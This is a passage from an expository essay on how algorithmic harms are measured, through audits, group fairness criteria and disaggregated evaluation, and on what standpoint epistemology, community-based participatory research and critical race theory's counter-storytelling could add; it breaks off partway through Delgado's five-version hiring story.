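# Community-based participatory research and standpoint epistemology as sources of knowledge about algorithmic harms

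## Algorithmic harm and the usual ways of measuring it

Companies and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, which patients receive extra care and which defendants wait for trial in jail. Web search engines are automated systems too. An algorithmic harm is an injury or disadvantage that results from how people build or use such a system. Most research on these harms tests the systems. A smaller body of work starts with the affected community, the people subject to a system's decisions or outputs whether or not they chose to use it. Its researchers think these people sometimes know things about the harms that builders and testers do not. They draw on standpoint epistemology, a family of philosophical views about how power shapes knowledge, and on community-based participatory research (CBPR), in which community members share control of a study with academics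 from the choice of question to the use of the results. What either approach could add depends on which harms the usual tests already detect.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five types. Two of the five have dominated the machine-learning literature since 2017.

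A harm of allocation occurs when a system denies someone a resource or an opportunity, such as a mortgage or a welfare benefit. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a case that researchers exposed in 2019. US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to select patients for additional care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

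A harm of representation occurs when a system's outputs demean a social group, stereotype it or leave it out. Shelby and colleagues include the example of a person in a lesbian partnership who was planning to marry and searched for images of lesbian weddings, but kept getting straight ones. The results left out couples like hers, though nobody had refused her anything. She told the researchers who interviewed her that she was sick of it.

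A third type is the quality-of-service harm, in which a system works, but less well for some people than for others. Error rates measure this type more directly than the others. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems that made far more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones.

Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation. Lived experience is what a person knows from having gone through something. However, they drew their list of harms from scholarly writing, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the advocacy of community groups. The standard measuring tools are even further removed from lived experience, since they measure a system's inputs and outputs.

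### Algorithm audits

An algorithm audit systematically tests what a system does against a standard or a claim. The idea comes from audit studies in the social sciences, which have used experiments for decades to measure discrimination in housing and employment (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy 2021, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*). *AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues 2024) adds that the auditors must be separate from the team that engineered the system and that the work must aim to hold somebody accountable.

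*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits of public systems and sorts their methods into five types. Auditors may read the code, or query the system directly and collect its answers. They may write programs that pose as users, either without affecting real users or in a way that does affect them. They may also hire real users to run the tests.

Bandy also excluded nine studies because they dealt with how people experience or perceive a system. One was an interview study about an algorithm that scores neighbourhoods for "walkability". This is a reasonable way to define an audit, because interviews about a score do not test how the algorithm arrives at it. But under this definition, even a careful, accurate account of life under a system falls outside the audit literature.

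Experience could still enter at an earlier stage, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls "harms discovery", when auditors find out that there is a system to examine and choose which harms to look for. Bandy's five methods help only after somebody has made that choice. Birhane and colleagues' definition likewise requires "articulated expectations" against which to judge the system, so an audit cannot test for a harm that no one has yet put into words. An audit can also miss harms because its standard is poor. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) points to research showing that an audit can meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely.

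### Group fairness criteria

The standard in an audit for discrimination is often a group fairness criterion, which requires some statistic of a system's decisions to come out equal across groups. Suppose that a lender's model gives each applicant a score $S$ and approves some of them ($\hat{Y}=1$), that some applicants would in fact repay ($Y=1$), and that $A$ is the applicant's group. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, a paper critical of the whole approach, describe four versions:

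- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of every group, so $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$ does not vary with $A$.
- Equality of odds: among people who would repay, every group runs the same risk of a wrongful refusal, and among people who would default, every group has the same chance of a wrongful approval. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y, A)$ does not vary with $A$.
- Equal opportunity: the same requirement, but for only one of the two outcomes, usually the people who would repay.
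- Calibration: among people with the same score, the same proportion repay whatever their group, so $P(Y=1 \mid S, A)$ does not vary with $A$.

Demographic parity and equality of odds can conflict. If 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another would repay, a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 130 people. It makes no mistakes, so equality of odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the approval rates are 80% and 50%. To restore parity, the lender must refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who will not. Mathematics can't determine which criterion is right.

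The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica showed that Black and white defendants received high risk scores at different rates. Its developer, Northpointe, reanalysed the same data and defended the program using other measures.

The formulas also leave open what $A$ ranges over. Somebody has to choose the groups before anyone can compute anything.

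### How an average hides a group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. Barocas and colleagues avoid calling this an audit, because an audit usually examines procedures and documentation as well. Disaggregated evaluation describes gaps between groups but includes no rule about how large a gap is acceptable.

The argument for it is based on arithmetic. In a hypothetical system with 10,000 users, one group makes up 5% of users and has an error rate of 20%, while everyone else has an error rate of 2%.

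| | Users | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| All users | 10,000 | 290 | 2.9% |

An overall error rate of 2.9% looks low, even if the rate is 20% for one user in twenty and 2% for everyone else. The average is also a poor guide to what to fix. If the developers halve the smaller group's error rate, to 10%, the average falls to 2.4%. If they halve everyone else's instead, it falls to 1.95%. A team that judges repairs by the average will therefore prefer the second, which does nothing for the users with the highest error rate.

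Splitting the figures by group reveals the problem only if the test data record who belongs to the group. Suppose the data record only each user's sex, and the group, like the rest of the users, is half men and half women. The error rate is then 2.9% for both men and women. The evaluator correctly reports that the system treats the sexes equally, but the report does not show the problem affecting the 500 people. Even if the data identify the group, they must include enough of its members to reveal the problem. A sample of 200 users would contain about ten of them, and the system would have about a one in nine chance of making no errors on those ten.

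Hidden stratification is the engineering term for strong overall performance that conceals weak performance on a subgroup. Some training methods aim to improve results for the worst-served group instead of the average, but *CIFA* (2026), a paper on auditing face analysis, notes that these methods also depend on meaningful subgroup definitions.

*Gender Shades*, the 2018 study that did most to popularise disaggregated evaluation, shows how much work it can take to measure a system's performance on a particular group. According to Barocas and colleagues, the researchers wanted to know how well commercial programs that classify faces by gender performed on women with darker skin. Such women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one standard test set and 4.4% in another, so the researchers built their own set from the official photographs of members of six national parliaments and labelled the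 skin tones. All three programs they tested had a higher error rate on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall, so separate figures for gender and for skin tone would have understated the problem.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) observes that most institutions that audit for fairness lack complete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. US lenders have tested their models under fair-lending law for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. It reports that lenders commonly estimate an applicant's race from surname and address because they are wary of asking. They then compare outcomes using measures such as the adverse impact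 ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's (50/80, or 0.625, in the loan example above). One engineer said that the testing mostly covered race and sex, though the law protects other characteristics as well, and that firms were "not very interested" in working out tests for the rest because the regulators seemed satisfied. Even where fairness testing is best established, then, the choice of which groups to test depends a good deal on what regulators expect.

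### The 2020 proposal

Hanna and colleagues at Google argued that categories have a more basic problem than missing data. They wrote that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of history, institutions and how people treat one another. They point out that ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the subject of the field's most famous debate, used racial labels from a Florida sheriff's office. One of the ProPublica journalists told them he did not know how the county had assigned those labels.

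They also argue that race has several dimensions, and that measurements of them can differ. The race a person reports on a form may suit a study of disease rates, while the race a stranger would assign on sight is more relevant to a study of racial profiling. Using the wrong measure may understate the disparity. In their view, group fairness criteria add a further distortion because the formulas treat groups as interchangeable. Swapping the group labels leaves the mathematics unchanged, although the groups' histories are completely different.

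They still consider racial data necessary for finding disparities, but they want researchers to justify the categories they use and to study racism as well as race. Their example is predictive policing, where the problem is visible without disaggregating error rates. A survey of 13 US jurisdictions found nine whose systems took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

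The complaint fits how researchers used race in their datasets better than how they wrote about it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) reviewed 60 papers that mentioned race, all from the field's leading conference between 2018 and 2020. Twenty-four of them used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes. Only 13 of the 60 gave any reason for their choice, and sometimes the reason was just that the data came that way. One team whose data had no sensitive attribute used "the first binary feature" as a substitute. But openly biological notions of race were rare, and the papers usually described race in legal, social or political terms.

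Hanna and colleagues make their proposal about the affected communities themselves in section 5.5, just before the conclusion. In the first four of its six sentences, they argue that work on fairness should start from the injustices that oppressed groups themselves identify, an idea they credit to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In the last two, they turn to public health, whose scholars "prioritize community-based participatory approaches" that are grounded in critical race theory and feminist standpoint epistemology and treat the lived experience of marginalised groups as an essential source of knowledge. They give no citation in those two sentences, although in an earlier section they name one such method, Public Health Critical Race Praxis, which adapts critical race theory to health research.

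Relatively few papers have taken up the suggestion. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 4,226 they classified as AI ethics, 94 had participatory or community-centred design as their main subject, and about one in ten used data from participants of any kind.

The passage is six sentences long, which is hardly enough to set out a method, and it leaves the difficult questions open. It does not explain why having gone through something should count as knowing about it, or why disadvantage should help a person to know instead of merely giving her a reason to care. It gives no guidance on how to collect such knowledge, including whom to ask, who chooses the questions, and what to do when members of a community disagree. It also does not address what experience can prove.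 The person searching for lesbian weddings could see the harm on her own screen, but a patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over knew at most that no offer of extra care had come. That patient would have needed other people's scores and medical records to find out that race played a part.

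## The claims of standpoint epistemology and the objections to them

Standpoint epistemology, also called standpoint theory, grew out of a debate among philosophers and social scientists about whether disadvantage can help a person know things. They first considered factory workers and later women's work at home, long before anyone asked the question about software. Supporters of the theory disagree on many points, and critics have often attacked a version that almost nobody defends.

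### From the factory to the household

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel, who argued that we understand oppression better from the slave's position than from the master's. Marx and Engels made a similar claim about the working class, and the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács developed it in a 1922 essay. Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, summarise his reasoning. Factory owners tend to accept capitalism as natural and just because their class created it. Workers are constrained by arrangements they did not choose, and the usual justifications for those arrangements fit badly with their daily experience. They therefore have a better chance of noticing that people made these arrangements and could make different ones.

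In 1983 the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock applied the argument to the division of labour between men and women. Wylie (2012) explains in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that Hartsock started from the fact that women worked for wages and also did most of the work of raising children and running households. Hartsock argued that this work gave them direct experience of social relations that men could ignore. The sociologist Dorothy Smith applied the idea to research methods, advising researchers to begin with people whose work goes unnoticed and to use those people's categories instead of their own. With Alison Griffith she studied how much the ordinary school day depends on mothers who tutor, make lunches and volunteer. Patricia Hill Collins, also a sociologist, found that her discipline's assumptions about "the family" and the causes of poverty did not match her own working-class Black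 experience.

Feminists were finding errors caused by bias in the work of competent, honest researchers, and the philosopher of science Sandra Harding asked why these errors had taken so long to come to light. Most of the people who found them had political commitments, which spoil research according to the usual view of science. Wylie thinks standpoint theory is best understood as an attempt to explain how such people could have found the errors.

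### Four theses

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, lists four theses that standpoint theorists combine in different ways. Not all of them accept all four.

- Situated knowledge: what people know is partial, and it depends on their history, their values and the concepts available to them.
- Inversion: socially marginalised people have an advantage in knowing certain things.
- Achievement: nobody acquires a standpoint automatically. It takes work.
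- The methodological imperative: at least some research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because it will then describe society more accurately.

The achievement thesis depends on a distinction between a social location and a standpoint. A social location is a person's place in a society's relations of power, and everyone has one. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how power shapes knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Terri Elliot, in which two people approach the same building. One sees an entrance, while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. Her social location lets her notice the missing ramp without needing any theory. She would begin to develop a standpoint if she worked out, probably with other people, why the architects had assumed that every visitor could climb stairs.

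The situated knowledge thesis is fairly easy to accept. Mechanics know more about cars than other people do, and explaining why doesn't require a philosophical theory. The inversion thesis is a bolder claim because it links social disadvantage to an advantage in knowledge, so it needs an account of how one leads to the other.

### Where an advantage could come from

The simplest proposal is that marginalised people come across better evidence. *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) illustrates this with Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a Black domestic worker who takes a temporary job with a rich white family in North Carolina. The family assumes she is stupid and talks in front of her as if she were not there. She also cleans up their messes and takes out their rubbish, so she sees things that even close relatives do not. When something puzzles her, she asks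 Miz Minnie, who knows a great deal about the town's white families because she knows the people who work for them. Blanche's living depends on judging her employers' characters quickly, and she has no stake in their version of events.

Wylie calls someone in this position an insider-outsider. Blanche has to understand her employers' world to get by in it, but they don't need to understand hers. The same asymmetry exists under colonial rule. The Māori, for example, had to learn English, while the colonisers could manage without learning Māori. Blanche is fictional, and she solves the murder because her author wrote the story that way. The novel therefore shows how an advantage could arise but doesn't prove that anyone has one, although Collins made similar observations about what real Black domestic workers knew.

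Members of the dominant group may also have misleading evidence. Tilton mentions that bigots tend to hide their bigotry when its targets are absent, and that marginalised people sometimes find it safer to behave as the stereotype predicts. A white employer could therefore spend years with Black employees and find his prejudices confirmed.

Motive is another possible source. People who lose from an arrangement have a reason to find out how it works, while those who gain from it have a reason not to. Marginalised people are therefore likely to put in more effort, but they can still reach the wrong answer, for example by stopping at the first explanation that supports a grievance. Motives can also work in the other direction. Wylie and Sismondo point out that insider-outsiders can be fierce defenders of the status quo because their own place in it is insecure.

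Shared experience can also lead people to invent concepts that others lack. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, gives the example of colorism, or prejudice in favour of lighter skin. A reader who has the concept is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Once someone has pointed this out, anyone can check it by counting covers. Wylie (2012) describes ideas with a similar history, such as "glass ceiling" and "the second shift" (a day's housework on top of a day's paid work). These phrases came into use in the 1970s and 1980s as feminists tried to name what women were experiencing. Researchers have since used national databases to measure many of the inequalities that such phrases describe. This is good evidence that experience can lead to useful concepts, but it doesn't show how often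 that happens, because nobody keeps a record of the concepts that proved useless.

Finally, marginalised people may think of hypotheses that others overlook. Theories of human evolution used to assume that hunting by men had made us human. Anthropologists who paid attention to women in foraging societies found that in some regions the women supplied as much as 70% of the group's food. Some of it was small game, which earlier researchers had recorded as "hunted" if men caught it and "gathered" if women did. The anthropologists proposed that women's foraging had driven human evolution instead. Within a decade, feminist critics found the new theory as one-sided as the old one. The outsiders had noticed something important that the field had missed, but their hypothesis needed testing as much as any other.

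Archaeologists studying the earliest Americans largely overlooked evidence from within their own field. Specialists described these people as hunters of mammoth and bison, and then struggled to explain how they had survived once the animals died out. Joan Gero found that men in the field mostly studied hunting weapons, while women mostly studied small cutting tools, which bore traces of much more varied foraging. But other researchers cited women less often unless the women had published with a male co-author, and the field kept trying to solve a problem that arose partly because it had neglected the women's results.

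Another possible advantage on Tilton's list is that marginalised people may produce accounts that make it easier to imagine a fairer society. That would be a reason to value an account, but not to think it true.

### Essentialism and automatic privilege

The two standard charges against standpoint theory are essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group, such as women, share a fixed nature, and automatic privilege, the idea that people know better simply because they belong to an oppressed group. Wylie replied in 2003 that everyone in the debate rejects both ideas, and that it is not clear any standpoint theorist ever held either.

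Her reply is mostly fair, but she acknowledges that Hartsock's original paper relied partly on object relations theory, a branch of psychoanalysis. In the version Hartsock used, boys form their identity by separating themselves from the mother who raises them and girls form theirs by identifying with her, so men and women grow up with different ways of thinking. Harding found a serious problem with this in 1986. Writers on African thought were attributing to Africans, men included, the traits that feminists had attributed to women, such as a sense of being continuous with nature. Women did most of the childcare in both Europe and Africa, so childcare could not explain why African and European men supposedly thought differently. Harding thought it more plausible that Europeans had defined both Africans and women as the opposite of European men.

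Wylie's version keeps Hartsock's argument about work and power but drops the psychoanalysis. People can share circumstances without sharing a nature. Most tenants, for example, know more than homeowners do about how landlords behave.

Automatic privilege is implausible for the simpler reason that, as Tilton notes, some marginalised people sincerely believe the ideology that justifies their position. Wylie therefore treats it as an open empirical question whether a particular social location helps with a particular problem. This makes the theory much easier to defend, but it also leaves the theory predicting very little by itself. Toole's *Demarginalizing Standpoint Epistemology* cites the philosopher Kristen Intemann's worry that people tend to interpret standpoint epistemology in ways that make it either false or trivial. Wylie's version avoids being trivial only if somebody does the empirical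 work of finding out which social locations help with which problems.

### What makes one account less distorted than another

Susan Hekman raised a harder objection in 1997. Standpoint theorists claimed that research starting from women's lives would give a less distorted picture of society, but Hekman said they offered no argument for this. To call one picture less distorted than another, they needed some idea of an undistorted picture, but they also held that everyone sees the world from a particular position.

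Wylie answered by taking the idea of objectivity apart. People sometimes use the word for a neutral researcher and sometimes for a well-supported claim, and a partisan can produce a well-supported claim. For claims, she treats objectivity as a family of virtues:

- empirical depth, or fidelity to a rich body of local evidence
- empirical breadth, or how far the claim extends to other settings
- internal coherence
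- inferential robustness
- consistency with well-established knowledge in other areas
- explanatory power

No claim can maximize all of these qualities at once, so researchers have to trade one against another. Wylie mentions workers in the *maquiladoras*, factories in Mexico that produce goods for export. The workers know in detail how managers manipulate working conditions to get the most out of them, but may know little about the movements of capital that brought the factory there from West Virginia and could take it on to Indonesia. An economist may understand those movements and have no idea what happens on the factory floor. The workers' account has more depth and the economist's has more breadth, and which is better depends on what one wants to find out.

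This gives Hekman the standard she asked for. One account is less distorted than another, for a given purpose, if it has more of the virtues that the purpose requires. A researcher could abuse this standard by choosing the virtues that favour the people she already agrees with. To guard against this, she can decide what the question requires before judging who has answered it best.

Hekman and the philosopher Helen Longino both pressed a related objection, now known as the bias paradox. If all knowledge is situated, nobody has a neutral position from which to rank standpoints, yet standpoint theorists rank some marginalised standpoints above dominant ones. If they give up the ranking, they seem to end up with relativism, in which each group has a separate truth, but if they claim a neutral position, they contradict their premise that all knowledge is situated.

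Harding responded by calling for "strong objectivity", meaning that researchers should examine their own assumptions and the social conditions of their work as critically as they examine their data. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the paradox, because somebody still has to judge that examination. Quill Kukla argued that a person's race or gender can itself help justify a belief, because some features of the world are easier to perceive from certain positions.

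Kristina Rolin's answer is more convincing. She argued that the paradox arises only if an impartial standard has to rest on beliefs that come from no social position. In practice, people judge disputes by standards that nobody involved currently has a reason to doubt, even though those standards have a history too. Suppose a man and a woman disagree about whether their colleagues interrupt women more often in meetings. They can agree to count the interruptions, and the count can prove one of them wrong even though both of them have a social position. If they can't agree on what an interruption is, they will have to look for another standard they both accept, and they may not find one.

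### How oppression can damage knowledge

Another objection to the inversion thesis is that oppression often leaves people less informed. The philosopher Uma Narayan, a supporter of standpoint theory, observed that oppression works partly by keeping people from education. Oppressed people may know in detail how oppression affects their daily lives without knowing how it started or what sustains it. The patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over lacked this kind of information.

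Ideology can also distort the experience itself. Toole argues that people tend to interpret what happens to them through the prevailing ideology, so their experience appears to confirm it. Walter and Mossner's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (2026) describes a woman who feels vaguely uneasy about a sexist compliment while believing she ought to feel flattered. Her unease is evidence that something is wrong, but her beliefs give her a reason to dismiss it.

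So the same disadvantage can give a person evidence and take away the means to interpret it. Which effect is stronger probably depends a lot on the question. People are more likely to be right about what a landlord or manager does to them than about why rents or wages are falling.

### What outsiders could learn

Lidal Dror asked in 2023 whether oppressed people have an advantage in understanding oppression that nobody else could have, even in principle. Walter and Mossner, who disagree with Dror, describe the thought experiment at the centre of the argument. Jane is a white activist who has learned all the facts about the oppression of Black Americans that a person can learn without being Black, but she still doesn't know how that oppression feels. Dror grants that this is a real gap but denies that it puts her at a disadvantage in understanding how racism operates. In Dror's view, most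 claims about oppression concern how people treat one another, and their truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

In Dror's view, oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression because they tend to have more relevant evidence and more reason to care. But other people could acquire both, so the advantage is contingent. Dror suggests that historians and social scientists who can do systematic research are the best placed of all. The one exception is a claim whose truth depends on the experience itself. For instance, whether an airport search is humiliating depends partly on how it feels to the people being searched.

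Walter and Mossner reply that some knowledge of oppression is thoroughly emotional, and that detached study can't fully replace it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Goldie, in which a person knows that the ice on a lake is dangerous, then slips and hears it crack. The danger hasn't changed, but fear gives the person a new way of understanding it. They also cite the writer Julia Serano, who knew before her gender transition that women faced discrimination, but felt she understood it only after men directed their fury at her as a woman.

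Serano's account is good evidence that experience can teach something that facts do not. It is weaker evidence that this extra knowledge helps answer questions about how discrimination works, and Walter and Mossner acknowledge that emotional knowledge is not superior merely because it is different. They also argue that the same comment may be harassment or flirtation depending on how its target experiences it, but Dror's exception already seems to cover this case. It is still disputed how many claims about oppression fall under that exception. Dror seems to be right about claims concerning causes and frequencies.

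Jane doesn't resemble any actual researcher, because she already has all the facts and never has to decide which ones to look for. Most of the proposed advantages of marginalised people arise at that stage, when somebody has to notice that there is something to investigate. Even if Dror is right about what outsiders could know in principle, they may still depend on other people's experience in practice.

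### Whether privileged people are doomed to ignorance

Tilton is worried about a different mistake. Many people have concluded from standpoint theory that members of dominant groups can't understand the oppression of others and shouldn't try. She reconstructs the argument as follows:

- P1: Only people in a marginalised social position can achieve the standpoint that corresponds to it.
- P2: People without that standpoint face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.
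- Conclusion: Socially dominant people face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.

A limit is "strong" if people cannot escape it and "substantive" if it affects important matters. Tilton found support for both premises in the literature. Sharon Crasnow wrote that marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for the privilege that comes with a standpoint, and Collins described Black women's "angle of vision" as unavailable to others. P1 is tempting because it looks like a moderate alternative to automatic privilege. Under P1, only marginalised people can know better, though they do not always do so.

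Tilton thinks the conclusion is false and politically damaging. If privileged people cannot help being ignorant, nobody can blame them for it. This contradicts philosophers such as Charles Mills, who argued that white people actively maintain their ignorance about race because it suits them. The conclusion would also leave research on combined forms of oppression to people who suffer from several at once, few of whom get academic jobs.

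Her counterexample compares two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller's important 1975 book argued that rape is a means of social control, but, as Angela Davis pointed out, it also drew on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Gerda Lerner had already criticised that myth in 1972. Brownmiller's race helps to explain her mistake, but it can't have made the mistake inevitable, since Lerner was white too. One such case is enough to refute a claim about what people cannot know, but it doesn't show how many people overcome the limits.

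If the conclusion is false, so is at least one premise. Tilton considers keeping P1 and weakening P2. One way is to limit the advantages of a standpoint to small ones, like a city dweller's ease in moving through crowds. But people pick these up without effort, so they hardly count as achievements. Another is to accept that outsiders can reach the same critical understanding but deny that theirs is a standpoint. Tilton calls this arbitrary because the label would no longer mark any difference in knowledge. She therefore rejects P1 and concludes that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people can achieve Black feminist ones.

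Marginalisation still matters in her account because it gives people evidence that society has imposed their roles on them, friction between the stereotypes and what they know of themselves, and an incentive to look into both. These help them develop a standpoint, which others can then learn from them. Lerner's passage fits this well, since she credits Black women with having seen the connection early and clearly. Learning a standpoint takes some effort, however. Tilton cites Mariana Ortega's description of white feminists who read and quote women of colour with the best intentions and still misunderstand them.

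### Toole's comparison with expertise

Toole agrees that outsiders can achieve a standpoint, and she tries to make the advantage less mysterious by defining it in terms that other philosophers already use. A person has an epistemic advantage on a question if she has more relevant evidence or reasons better with the evidence she has. For example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither has a reason to trust her own answer more. But if one of them has had too much wine, or never looked at the bill, the other has an advantage.

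Toole then distinguishes the advantages of a marginalised social location from the privilege of a marginalised standpoint. People achieve a standpoint through consciousness-raising, in which they meet in groups, compare their experiences and look for patterns. She likens this to medical training. A doctor and a patient can read the same list of symptoms, but the doctor has the concepts needed to understand what they mean. Marginalised people start with an advantage because they have had some of the experiences themselves. Others can learn about those experiences from testimony and observation, which helps to answer the objection that real evidence has to be open to everyone.

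The comparison is useful up to a point. Medical schools examine their students, and patients' outcomes provide a further test of what doctors have learned. Toole describes consciousness-raising as both necessary and sufficient for epistemic privilege, but its sufficiency is hard to accept, because people comparing experiences may find a real pattern or talk one another into a false one. Neither Toole nor Tilton offers a way to tell who has achieved a standpoint, and both say they are leaving the problem for later. Until someone solves it, the safest course is to judge such a group's claims one at a time, as with the magazine covers.

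### Achievement or a majority vote

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright thinks that the achievement thesis does more harm than good. If a standpoint is an achievement, somebody has to decide what counts as achieving it, and he suspects that people with doctorates in the humanities will do so. They would then deny that marginalised people who disagree with them have a standpoint. Bright proposes defining a group's standpoint on a question as the view that would win a majority vote among its members.

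He supports this with Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each of them independently has a probability $p$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each voter is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With 101 voters who each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The probability instead approaches 0 if each voter is more likely to be wrong. If each of the 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

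Defenders of the achievement thesis reply that ideology can affect marginalised people too. They may believe stereotypes about their own group or about others, and a vote would count those beliefs along with the rest. In terms of the theorem, ideology can push $p$ below one half, and it can give many voters the same mistaken belief, so their errors are no longer independent. The defenders also think Bright makes achievement sound too rigid. They regard a standpoint as an analysis that people keep revising, and they think it fails by its own standards if it does not fit the experience of the group's members.

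Both sides have a point, partly because they want different things from a standpoint. Bright wants an accurate report of what a group thinks, which academics often assume they know already. His opponents want an explanation of how power has shaped what the group thinks, and no vote can provide that. The numbers suggest a rough division of labour. Wheelchair users have direct evidence about whether a building's lift works, so a majority of them is very likely to be right. On why the owner has not repaired it, they may all have heard the same false excuse. (Who may speak for a group that has not voted is a separate problem.)

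### A claim about who is likely to know what

The inversion thesis survives these objections only in a version that Wylie and Sismondo call modest. On a particular question, people in a particular social location may be more likely than others to have the relevant evidence, to look for it, to have a concept that fits it or to think of a hypothesis that others have missed. The claim concerns likelihoods, so a few ignorant insiders or well-informed outsiders do not refute it. It applies only to the question at hand, and it can turn out to be false.

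A study of archaeology by Wylie, a philosopher of science who specialises in the field, shows what evidence for such a claim can look like. Archaeologists took no interest in questions about gender until the mid-1980s, long after historians and anthropologists did. Wylie assumed that feminists had introduced the subject, and surveyed participants in the first major international conference on it, in Calgary in 1989. Women made up 80% of the presenters, compared with 36% of the members of the main American professional society. But more than half of the women said they were not feminists, and few participants had any background in feminist scholarship. About 60% of the women were between 26 and 40, twice the proportion among the men, and most had entered the profession when its share of women was rising fast.

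Wylie hypothesizes that working in a masculine profession had made the women notice assumptions about gender that their male colleagues took for granted. If she is right, their social location made a difference even though most had no feminist standpoint and did not want one. That would count against theorists who hold that only achieved standpoints give insight. However, the survey covered people who had chosen to attend a conference on gender, so it can't establish how common such insight was among women archaeologists in general. It is also better evidence about who asks new questions than about who answers them correctly. To test who answers correctly, researchers would have to put the same questions to people inside and outside a group and check both sets of answers against a source independent of both.

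## Experience as knowledge in critical race theory and public health

Standpoint theorists were asking how disadvantage in general could help people know things. During the same period, the American legal scholars who developed critical race theory argued more narrowly that people who face racism can identify features of it that seemingly neutral rules hide. Public health researchers later built a research method on this theory, called Public Health Critical Race Praxis, which Hanna and colleagues mentioned in their 2020 paper on algorithmic fairness.

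### A theory from the law schools

*Exploring public health education's integration of critical race theories* (Collins, Smith and colleagues, 2023) traces critical race theory to the 1970s. Scholars of race were then breaking with critical legal studies, a radical school of legal thought, because they still wanted to use legal rights against racism. Students and professors at elite law schools spent years contesting hiring and teaching decisions that they considered racist. According to Ford and Airhihenbuwa (2010), in *Critical Race Theory, Race Equity, and Public Health*, a group of them met in 1989, wrote down their shared principles and coined the theory's name.

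Critical race theorists see racism as an ordinary part of American life. *Beyond Virtue-Signaling*, a paper on equity in public health, describes their principle of "interest convergence", which holds that minorities gain ground only when their interests line up with those of white people.

If racism is ordinary, a rule can sustain it without mentioning race, and people who benefit from the rule may never notice. Delgado (1989), in *Storytelling for Oppositionists and Others*, compares shared assumptions to eyeglasses that people have worn so long that they rarely examine them. People who lose out under the rule have more reason to look. This is the inversion thesis applied to race. Ford and Airhihenbuwa define experiential knowledge as the result of "critical analysis of one's personal experiences", so an impression alone doesn't qualify. They also accept that, among people who constantly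 encounter racism, some learn to ignore it, some become good at detecting it, and some come to see it in any unfair treatment. Anyone who relies on their testimony needs a way to tell these groups apart.

### One job interview in five versions

Counter-storytelling means telling stories that challenge an accepted account. Delgado, a law professor, argued for it with an invented story, which he tells five times. In the story, a leading law school interviews John Henry, a Black civil rights lawyer, and turns him down.

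In the "stock story", the one the institution tells about itself, a white professor explains the decision to a student. The professor says the faculty discussed Henry for two hours and would love to hire a qualified Black candidate, but there are very few, and Henry has never published in a legal journal. Delgado points out that nobody in this conversation questions the hiring criteria. Henry's version is that half the audience at his talk looked bored or puzzled, and that the school wants a Black professor who will never challenge anyone. He sues, and a judge dismisses the case because Henry has no example of obvious discrimination. The fourth version is a furious speech that a student leader gives a few days after students hear of the rejection. The faculty dismiss him as an extremist.

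The last version is an anonymous leaflet about how law schools hire. In September, its author explains, the appointments committee looks for a "mythic figure" who came first or second at a leading school and clerked for the Supreme Court. It would gladly hire such a person of any race. By February it has not found enough of them and still needs somebody to teach Trusts and Estates, so it settles for a candidate who falls somewhat short of the ideal but whom someone on the faculty can vouch for. The professors mostly know people like themselves, so this candidate is almost always a straight white man. White candidates therefore get a second chance at a job that minority candidates do not.

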